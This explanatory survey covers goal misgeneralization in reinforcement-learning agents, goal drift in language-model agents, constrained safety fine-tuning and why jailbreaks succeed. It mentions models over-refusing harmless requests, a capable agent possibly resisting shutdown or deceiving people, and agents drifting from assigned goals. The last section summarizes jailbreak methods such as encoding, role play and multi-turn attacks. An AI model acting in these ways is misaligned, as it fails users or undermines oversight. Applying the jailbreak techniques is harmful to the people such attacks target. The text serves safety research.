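An agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. The drawer-opening robot arm's objective left out the safety cost. In the experiments below, the reward is correct on every training level, but the agents learn to pursue a different goal that would earn almost as much reward there.

### Keeping skills and keeping the goal

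Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (2019) splits robustness under distribution shift into two quantities. Capability robustness is how well an agent keeps its skills when conditions change. Objective robustness, which Mikulik calls alignment, is how well the agent keeps pursuing the goal its designers intended.

Suppose an agent in a video game has learned to cross levels full of obstacles and collect a coin at the far right. The designers then change the obstacles and move the coin to the middle. Four things can happen:

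| | Heads for the coin | Heads for the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| **Still clears obstacles** | Collects the coin | Runs past the coin to the end |
| **No longer clears obstacles** | Dies on the way to the coin | Dies on the way to the end |

An agent that dies early may never show where it was heading, so its goal is harder to identify. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level shows goal misgeneralization, which Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey called an objective robustness failure in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

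Goal misgeneralization may be the worst of the four outcomes because the agent's skills serve the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could follow an expert bot during training. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

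Mikulik concludes that we might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. A very capable system might even use its skills to stop people from shutting it down. However, confusion is safer only where doing nothing is safe, and a car on a motorway can't safely do nothing.

### The CoinRun experiments

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of a game called CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents were rewarded only for reaching it. On test levels with the coin in a random accessible place, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end of the level.

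The researchers counted a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it reached the end of the level without getting the coin. They measured capability failures on levels like those in training, so that rate does not show whether moving the coin also made the agents less capable. But every goal failure shows that the agent kept some skill, because it had to cross the whole level.

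An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often agents would have hit an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some influence on their behavior.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal failures, and higher percentages reduced them further. The original levels varied enough for the agents to learn to cross unfamiliar terrain, but the agents did not learn to seek the coin, because it was always at the end of the level.

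Other tests showed that the reward can leave the goal undetermined. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, since the training reward was consistent with either. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. After being trained in mazes where keys were scarce, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

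An agent may also have more than one goal. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got that far. The actor seems to have learned "go right" and the critic "be at the wall".

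Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. For a path $\tau$ through the environment, they compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first averages over possible goals $R$, and the second over simple fixed rules $d$ for reacting to what is nearby, where $\eta$ gives the prior weights. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is usually the larger of the two, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. On artificial paths in a grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 7% that aimless wandering was. The researchers generated those paths by rule instead of taking them from trained agents, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

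### Training on the worst levels

An agent can still learn the wrong goal when a few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that gets a reward for finding cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training levels and the maximum reward per level is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce that mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse could lose nearly all the available reward.

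They compare this with training against an adversary that picks the levels where the policy has the most regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best achievable return:

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within 0.01 of that optimum loses at most 0.01 on any level, and therefore on any mix of levels. The adversary has to maximize regret because, if it minimized return, it could pick levels where every policy does badly and the mouse would learn nothing.

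Ordinary training on random levels needed the cheese to be away from the corner in about 10% of levels to generalize correctly, while all the regret-based methods needed no more than 1%. The best of these methods used the true highest achievable return on each level, and it generalized correctly in three environments at every positive share of such levels tested, down to 0.001%. But when the same method had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training on a version of the keys-and-chests task. High returns were rare on the levels that reveal the wrong goal, so the method underestimated what a better policy could achieve there.

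Earlier researchers had promoted this kind of training as a way to keep agents' skills robust, so its effect on goals is a case of a method transferring from one use to another. The transfer requires an adversary that can find or create levels that reveal the wrong goal, and a reward that is correct on those levels.

### Language-model agents

Most tests of language-model agents give the goal in a prompt, so they measure whether an agent keeps an assigned goal, not which goal it learned in training. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), models managed a simulated stock portfolio to maximize profit or minimize emissions, while messages from staff and investors favoured the other aim. All four models drifted from their assigned goal to some extent. Adding a prompt instruction to ignore the other aim reduced the drift considerably.

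*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, and nearly all the drift disappeared. It returned in several models when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. In one version, the models had to switch from cutting emissions to making profit. Most put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell what they already held. They appeared to know the right goal without fully acting on it. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the prompt asked the models to use the whole budget, and the same models had done so in other settings. Only GPT-5.1 (2025) consistently recovered in the longest version.

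In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tested an agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in grids where it needed a key to open a door. It reached the target in every grid. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still reached the target 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were toward the key. The result resembles the keys-and-chests experiment, though the effect was weak, since about 97% of all moves were optimal.

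A model can also fall short without lacking the skill or pursuing another goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how well models did each part of a task and calculated how well they could do the whole. For example, if a model could build an 18 cm tower of blocks, random choices give 15 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm, it has used half of its relevant ability. Most models used less than their full ability, often because they measured the blocks less carefully when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

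In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions many times to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that were inconsistent. The researchers conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this share can be high even when a model makes almost no errors. Consistent errors also don't always come from a wrong goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question probably has a false belief.

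It is hard to predict which tendencies a model will carry into new situations. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show one trait at a time and measured the effect on 23 others. Training for cooperation, for example, made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. After the same training, the changes in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in the other models. The best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, correlated with the actual changes at only about 0.35.

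### Inner alignment as a robustness problem

Inner alignment means that a trained system's own goal matches the training objective, while outer alignment means that the objective matches what the designers want. Mikulik presents inner alignment as a robustness problem because training selects systems that do well on the objective. A system with the wrong goal should therefore still behave well on training data and go wrong only when the data change.

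Shah and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralization is a robustness failure, specifically one in which behaviour stays coherent. Langosco and colleagues argue that it is a natural category, like adversarial failures, with its own causes and dangers. Their CoinRun results support the claim about causes, because training on more varied obstacles helps an agent keep its skills, but only training on levels where the coin is away from the end helps it learn the right goal.

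That cause is not unique to agents, though. The coin's position is a spurious feature, like the colour of the digits in ColoredMNIST, and training on data that break the correlation helps in both cases. Goal misgeneralization therefore has a different cause from clumsiness but much the same cause as a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. It is more dangerous because an agent can act on the mistake over many steps.

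Inner alignment may also extend beyond OOD generalization. Langosco and colleagues note that a model that has learned to run its own search for good actions might deceive people or seek power even on the training distribution. Their experiments do not test this possibility.

### Failures that fit both descriptions

In the discussion under Mikulik's note, one reader asked for a capability failure that was not also a failure of objective. Another suggested an adversarial image of a panda that a classifier mislabels. The first reader asked why this was not a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. The example fits both descriptions, because the classifier may have lost its ability to recognize pandas, or it may still be good at detecting pixel patterns that went with pandas in training.

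Langosco and colleagues concede that an agent's skill and its goal are hard to separate in classifiers. They argue that separating them is easier in reinforcement learning, because skill roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding the reward. But an agent that falls into lava could be trying to reach a coin and failing, or it could be trying to reach the lava. We can't tell which from its behaviour without making assumptions about how competent it is.

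Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task in a new setting if, compared with learning from scratch, it needs only a little tuning to do the task well there. If the model is capable of the intended task but pursues a different one, its goal has misgeneralized. Even CoinRun is not a clear case by this test. The critic's estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible, so the agents may never have learned to notice coins. Langosco and colleagues trained new agents on each mix of levels instead of tuning the old ones, so they did not measure how quickly the old ones could learn. Capability under this test is also a matter of degree, since "a little tuning" has no natural cutoff.

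The two kinds of failure can share a remedy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and then judge whether those targets are reachable. Improving this judgment makes the agents more capable and also less likely to pursue bad targets.

### What a single score hides

Researchers usually measure OOD generalization with one number, the average loss or reward on new data. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin gets zero reward, the same as an agent that dies at the first obstacle, although the two need different training.

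Making an agent's skills more robust can worsen its out-of-distribution performance. Suppose an agent heads for the wrong place, where it incurs a penalty of 10, and scores zero if it doesn't get there. If better training raises its chance of getting there from 50% to 90%, its average score falls from $-5$ to $-9$. Researchers would see why only if they varied the goal separately from the obstacles.

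It is still reasonable to treat OOD generalization as one problem when developers can generate situations that distinguish the intended goal from others and correctly score the agent's behavior in them, because training to minimize worst-case regret then protects both the agent's skills and its goal. Without such situations, training in harder environments can improve the agent's skills but cannot teach it which of several equally rewarded goals its designers intended.

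## Experiments that treat safety as a constraint when fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on new examples. It can make the model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the new examples are harmless. One remedy is to treat safety as a constraint. The developer collects prompts with known safe answers, then trains the model on the new task while limiting how much less likely those answers become. A fine-tuned model may still lose its safe answers on prompts other than the collected ones, just as the diabetes agents became less safe with unfamiliar patients.

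### Putting a price on harm

This line of work began with Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, training then maximizes the language model's expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm within a limit, using the same kind of adjustable penalty as for constrained agents.

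Later methods changed parts of this recipe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the memory and computing needed to train three models, and notes that Safe RLHF relaxes a limit on the model's outputs to a limit on their expected cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, and HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. The 2026 paper's own method does not change the model's weights and applies the trade-off while the model generates its answer.

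### Limiting the average, the share or every prompt

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, measure safety by how much the model's likelihood of a known safe answer $\tilde y_i$ to a prompt $\tilde x_i$ has fallen:

$$\Delta_i=\log\pi_{\theta_0}(\tilde y_i\mid\tilde x_i)-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid\tilde x_i)$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the reference model, before fine-tuning, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, and $\Delta_i$ is the degradation. A degradation of 1 means the safe answer has become about 2.7 times less likely, and a negative value means it has become more likely.

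Suppose a developer has 100 such prompts and sets a limit of 0.1 on the average degradation. After fine-tuning, the degradation is $-0.05$ on 95 prompts and 2.0 on the other five. The average is $0.0525$, so the model passes, even though the safe answer has become about seven times less likely on those five prompts. The small improvements on the other 95 prompts lower the average and offset part of this damage.

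A chance constraint limits the share of prompts on which the degradation exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the model fails if the developer allows 4% of prompts to exceed it and just passes if the developer allows 5%. It would still pass at 5% if the five safe answers had become a thousand times less likely, because a chance constraint doesn't depend on the size of a violation. The average degradation would then be about 0.30, which violates the constraint on the average. A model can therefore satisfy either constraint while violating the other.

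A pointwise constraint limits the degradation to 0.1 on every prompt, so the model fails it in both cases. It is also the hardest constraint to meet, and a single mislabelled example can force an unnecessary loss of performance.

### The chance-constrained study

A small change to a model usually leaves the number of violations unchanged, so the count gives training no direction to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp, $\max(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),0)$, which is never below the count. In their main experiments the threshold $\tau$ is 0.1, the slope $\beta$ is 10 and the tolerated share is 5%. With these values the ramp equals $10\Delta_i$ for positive $\Delta_i$ and zero otherwise, so the constraint becomes

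$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(\Delta_i,0)\le0.005$$

This ensures that at most 5% of prompts exceed 0.1, since a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.005. But it is far stricter than the chance constraint. The model in the example has a value of 0.1, twenty times the limit. In effect, the researchers tested a tight limit on average degradation that gives no credit for prompts that improve.

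Their algorithm computes the ordinary fine-tuning update at each step and checks whether it would move the model toward a violation too quickly. If so, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The check roughly doubles the training time.

They tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers with safety labels, and used the resulting model as the reference. They then trained it on one of three tasks (judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic or solving school mathematics problems) using 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful answers unrelated to the task. They compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning and seven other defences, using a classifier to flag harmful answers to 700 new prompts.

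The mathematics task shows the trade-off best. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, in percent, with two of the other defences:

| Model | Harmful answers | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 | 28.0 |
| Reference, after safety training | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 13.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 36.0 | 26.7 |

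The constrained model was about as safe as the reference and solved more problems, but it did not outperform the original model, and its accuracy varied a good deal between runs. It gave up less accuracy on the easier tasks. On sentiment, the constrained model gave harmful answers to 34.0% of prompts and reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 54.6% and 97.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Raising the number of harmful examples from 50 to 500 increased its rate of harmful answers only from 31.1% to 34.0%.

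None of the seven defences enforces a limit on average degradation, so the comparison cannot show that limiting the share works better than limiting the average. Changing the tolerated share from 1% to 20% made little difference, which suggests that the exact form of the limit mattered less than having a strict one.

The limit is also set relative to the reference model, which may itself be unsafe. Training on safe answers made two of the three models more harmful on new prompts. The rate rose from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama. Constrained fine-tuning then kept both models near these higher rates.

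### The pointwise study

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, constrain how likely the model is to refuse. Their model has to stay close to a helpful reference model, subject to two constraints: its probability of giving a standard refusal must be high on every unsafe prompt and low on every safe one. Without the second constraint, a model could satisfy the first by refusing everything.

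Each training prompt has its own penalty weight, which grows while the model violates that prompt's limit. With a limit on the average across prompts, all prompts share one weight, which is too high for easy prompts that already comply and too low for hard ones. Lagrangian duality can leave a gap for neural networks, so the researchers add a squared penalty that closes it under certain conditions. In a relaxed version, any prompt's limit can loosen by $u$ with a penalty of $\beta u^2$, which keeps outliers from dominating the training.

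They trained Llama-7B, a small model from 2023, on about 12,000 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 ordinary instructions. On test prompts, the worst 5% of violations averaged 0.09 with pointwise limits, 0.31 with an average limit and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The table gives the models' behaviour in percent. For the win rate, a judge model compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with the starting model's, so 50% means equally good.

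| Training method | Win rate | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Harmless answers, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.9 |
| SafeDPO, safest setting | 15.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Average limit, medium | 44.2 | 70.0 | 88.0 |
| Average limit, strict | 41.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Pointwise limits | 45.0 | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| Pointwise limits, relaxed | 46.8 | 73.0 | 76.6 |

The strict average limit made the model about as safe on new prompts as the pointwise limits did, but it lowered helpfulness by nearly four more points. At lower levels of safety, neither approach was clearly better. The refusal rate is also a narrow measure, because it counts only answers that open with set phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the training used standard refusals.

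A separate experiment by Hounie and colleagues shows more clearly how an average limit lets good results on some kinds of prompt offset poor results on others. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to decide when to use a software tool, when to ask the user for missing information and when to respond that no tool fits. On a 100-point measure of accuracy, the model trained with an average limit scored 87.1 for responding that no tool fits but only 60.2 for asking. The model trained with pointwise limits scored 79.1 and 77.2 respectively. In a third task, ranking search results, tightening the average limit did not remove the large violations.

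### Limits that hold only in training

Hounie and colleagues also trained Llama-7B on a different safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, where pointwise limits changed the losses on training examples but barely changed those on test examples. After this failure, they built the BeaverTails training set from the three most common categories of harm, keeping only examples that at least three annotators had labelled unanimously. The good results therefore come from cleaner and narrower data.

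The results were similar for pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Compared with a method called SimPO, pointwise limits raised by 5% the share of training pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The two methods did equally well on test pairs.

In both cases the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so a limit can fail on new prompts even when nobody has deliberately changed the distribution. In this sense, meeting a limit on new prompts is an ordinary generalization problem. One likely reason for such failures is that a network with billions of parameters can meet thousands of separate limits by memorizing the examples. The scenario approach rules this out only for convex problems with far fewer variables than samples.

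Some failures would remain even with better generalization. The model with five badly degraded prompts in a hundred would pass the average limit even if the developer had unlimited data, because the limit permits that outcome. A limit can also measure the wrong thing. Entesari and Fazlyab repeated their experiment with a safer reference, a version of Qwen-3.5-4B whose rate of harmful answers had been reduced to 20.4% by another defence, Antibody. Constrained fine-tuning raised the rate to between 34.7% and 37.8%, depending on the task. They suggest that the likelihood of stored safe answers does not capture all of the extra safety, and that the new reference may have needed a tighter threshold. More prompts of the same kind would not help if the likelihood of the stored answers poorly predicts what the model itself writes.

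### The safety tax

Safety training can also damage abilities that no constraint protects. Researchers call the resulting loss of reasoning ability the "safety tax". Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, define it as the drop in a model's average score on reasoning tasks, or zero if the score does not drop.

Safety fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Its average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 40.7% with one dataset, 21.1% with another and 18.5% with DirectRefusal, which teaches short, fixed refusals.

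The researchers suspected that the model was learning to imitate text very unlike its own, since other models had written the examples. To test this, they had s1.1-7B reword each example before training on it. Its accuracy after training on DirectRefusal was 48.7% with the reworded examples and 18.5% with the originals, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Rewording also helped a 32-billion-parameter version, whose accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples but only to 60.1% with the reworded ones.

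Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning suffers more when the distribution shifts further, which they measured by comparing the model's answers to mathematics problems before and after safety training. This correlation is weak evidence about the safety data, because a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different answers anyway. The rewording experiment is better evidence because it changes the data directly. In one series with 600 examples, increasing the reworded share from none to all raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Rewording may also have changed the length and variety of the examples, so distance from the model's own writing may not explain the whole gain.

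*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training can weaken a model's other abilities even when the model wrote the training examples itself. The paper compares its method with *ThinkSafe* (2026), in which a model writes safe answers under an instruction to refuse and then trains on that fixed set. The answers are not updated as the model changes, and ordinary fine-tuning gives every token (a word or part of a word) equal weight. But when Fu and colleagues compared a model with a copy that had a safety instruction, the two differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer, where openings such as "Sure" commit the model to complying.

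In their method, the model writes new answers throughout training, and the copy with the safety instruction is used to correct each token. The method balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers did in all five models tested. The largest gain was 8.85 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

A few examples can teach a model to refuse harmful prompts, but it may then refuse harmless ones too. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten examples from the DirectRefusal dataset raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 38.3% to 89.3%. The model then answered only 51.8% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, all of which it had answered before. On a test with only harmful prompts, the fine-tuned model would appear to generalize very well. With a different dataset, R1-ACT, the model answered 43.8% of the harmless prompts after training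 on ten examples, all of them harmful. It answered 81.2% after training on the full dataset, which also teaches it to recognize harmless requests.

Sun and colleagues reverse the roles and make reasoning the constraint. At each step they compute one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and another for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

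$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning. For example, if $g_s=(3,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,2)$, the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. Entesari and Fazlyab use nearly the same geometry to protect safety from a new task. Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps. The gradient $g_r$ also comes from the mathematics, coding and other problems in the training set, so the correction does not protect kinds of reasoning that those problems leave out.

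## Tests of language-model safety training on unfamiliar and hostile prompts

A language model can refuse every harmful request in its training set and still answer unfamiliar or disguised ones. In the hostile case, an attacker writes a jailbreak to get a competent answer to a request that the model should refuse, unlike an attacker who alters an image to make a classifier err.

### Two explanations of why safety training fails

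In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt for which refusing conflicts strongly with the first two aims. Generalization is mismatched because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

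Competing objectives resemble a constraint with a fixed penalty. Suppose a model gives refusal a score of 0 and an answer a score of $h-\lambda c$, where $h$ is how well the answer follows the prompt, $c$ is its harm and $\lambda$ is the penalty. With $c=1$ and $\lambda=5$, the model refuses when $h$ is below 5, and an attacker succeeds by writing a prompt that raises $h$ to 6. A hard limit on harm would hold for any $h$. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes these failures as cases where the helpful objective takes priority over the harmless constraint. Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not remove the conflict, because it comes from the training objective.

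Greater ability can make mismatched generalization worse. When the researchers sent harmful requests in an unusual encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it did not understand the requests. The researchers conclude that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When the requests were made directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The most successful attacks exploited both conflicts between a model's training goals and gaps in what its safety training covered. One of these attacks succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude.

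The two weaknesses are hard to separate in practice. Role-play attacks mainly exploit competing objectives, yet all of them failed on Claude, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. Wider training coverage is a remedy for poor generalization, so these attacks seem to have depended on both weaknesses. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests it had learned to refuse the format itself. A stricter constraint in training would not remove the overlap, since even pointwise constraints can fail on new prompts.

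### The same request in a different form

Some jailbreaks change only the form of a request, for example by translating it or spreading it over several messages. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, define what it would take to resist them. Let $M$ link each input $x$ to an input with the same meaning and a different structure, and let $s(x)$ be 1 if the model's response to $x$ is safe and 0 otherwise. The model is safe across the link if a safe response to either input guarantees a safe response to the other:

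$$s(x)=s(M(x))\quad\text{for every linked pair}$$

This has the same structure as the invariance constraint in domain generalization, where changing the hospital must not change the diagnosis. It requires only consistency, so a model that answers every harmful request in both forms also satisfies it.

The researchers compared linked requests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% over several. When the text was in images, they succeeded 16.4% of the time with one image and 28.4% with several. These averages understate the inconsistency, because different requests often succeeded in different forms. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several messages, 8.3% worked only in a single message, and the remaining half worked both ways.

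A low attack success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the request. Attacks in images succeeded less often in Welsh or Tamil than in English, but the models rarely understood the Welsh and Tamil images. Those attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at reading such images, just as encoded requests were more dangerous with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 Turbo because GPT-4 understood them better.

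Broomfield and colleagues also built a defence on this idea. The model restates each input in plain English, the form its safety training covers best, and the system refuses the input if the model refuses the restatement. Against the two strongest image attacks on GPT-4o, the defence cut the attacks' success rate from 44% to 6%, while wrongful refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, allowed 7% of attacks but wrongly refused 42% of harmless inputs. The defence adds no safety training, so the gain comes entirely from making the existing training apply to unfamiliar forms.

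A defense that restates the input can only work when the model understands the input well enough to restate it. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, a workshop abstract by Gibbs, Broomfield and colleagues, calls solving that problem necessary but not sufficient for defending against attacks in general. Other attacks change what the request means or add noise that is meaningless to people.

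### Safety training in stages

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured attack success and answers to unfamiliar harmful requests. They began with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, here one safe and one unsafe. DPO makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one, using a fixed copy of the model as a reference. The pairs are normally shown in random order.

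Staged training presents them from easy to hard. To score a pair, the researchers have the untrained model write its own answer $\hat y$ and compare it with the safe answer $y^+$ and the unsafe answer $y^-$:

$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

Here $e$ is a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and a high $m$ means the pair is easy. The training has three stages of increasing difficulty, and the model from each stage becomes the reference for the next. Within a stage, training adds harder pairs at a decreasing rate, with about half in use after a quarter of the stage.

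The researchers used versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the original safety training. They tested them on three collections of harmful requests. To check that these requests differed from the training prompts, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998 for the three collections, compared with 0.503 for separating two halves of the training data.

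That shows a difference, but not one that necessarily matters for safety, since a classifier can also pick up on writing style. The results by topic are more informative. Topics that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. On these rare topics, 29.7% of answers were harmful after standard DPO and 7.5% after staged training. On common topics, the rates were 16.5% and 4.4%. Staged training therefore cut harmful answers by about three quarters on both, though Kumar and colleagues emphasize the larger drop in percentage points on rare topics. Even the rare topics were present in training.

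Over all test prompts, harmful answers fell from 23.5% to 9.9%. The average success rate of five automated attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The researchers also tested partial versions of the method, using two of the attacks. Averaged over the three models, the results in percent were:

| Training method | Harmful answers to new requests | Success of two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 23.5 | 34.6 |
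| Easy to hard, one stage | 19.3 | 29.9 |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1 | 27.2 |
| One stage, harder pairs added gradually | 13.9 | 23.9 |
| Full staged training | 9.9 | 15.7 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the two properties improved together across all five methods. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 1 to 3 points, and the models still almost never refused harmless requests. The gains were slight on the original versions of the models, which already had safety training and so gave few harmful answers.

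### Training on trick questions

Training on questions unrelated to safety might also teach a model to recognize disguised requests. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 72,000 trick questions derived from a Chinese internet forum, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to get there too. They used Fu and colleagues' method, in which a copy of the model corrects the model's own answers token by token, but gave the copy a hint about the trick instead of a safety instruction.

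The researchers compared four versions of each of three models. Some versions also had ordinary safety training on about 5,000 examples, none of them disguised attacks. The table gives the percentage of responses that a safety classifier labelled unsafe or controversial, averaged over the three models. Strata-Sword mixes plain and disguised requests, WildJailbreak contains only disguised ones, and SafeDialBench consists of longer conversations.

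| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 80.7 | 61.3 |
| Trick questions | 40.0 | 61.0 | 57.3 |
| Safety | 30.4 | 74.0 | 55.7 |
| Trick questions, then safety | 19.7 | 55.7 | 48.7 |

Trick questions alone lowered the rate in eight of nine comparisons. When both versions had safety training, adding trick questions lowered the rate in all nine, by 12 points on average. On WildJailbreak, trick questions alone helped more than safety training alone in every model, while on Strata-Sword the reverse was true. This suggests that safety training mainly teaches a model what to refuse, and that trick questions help it handle disguised requests.

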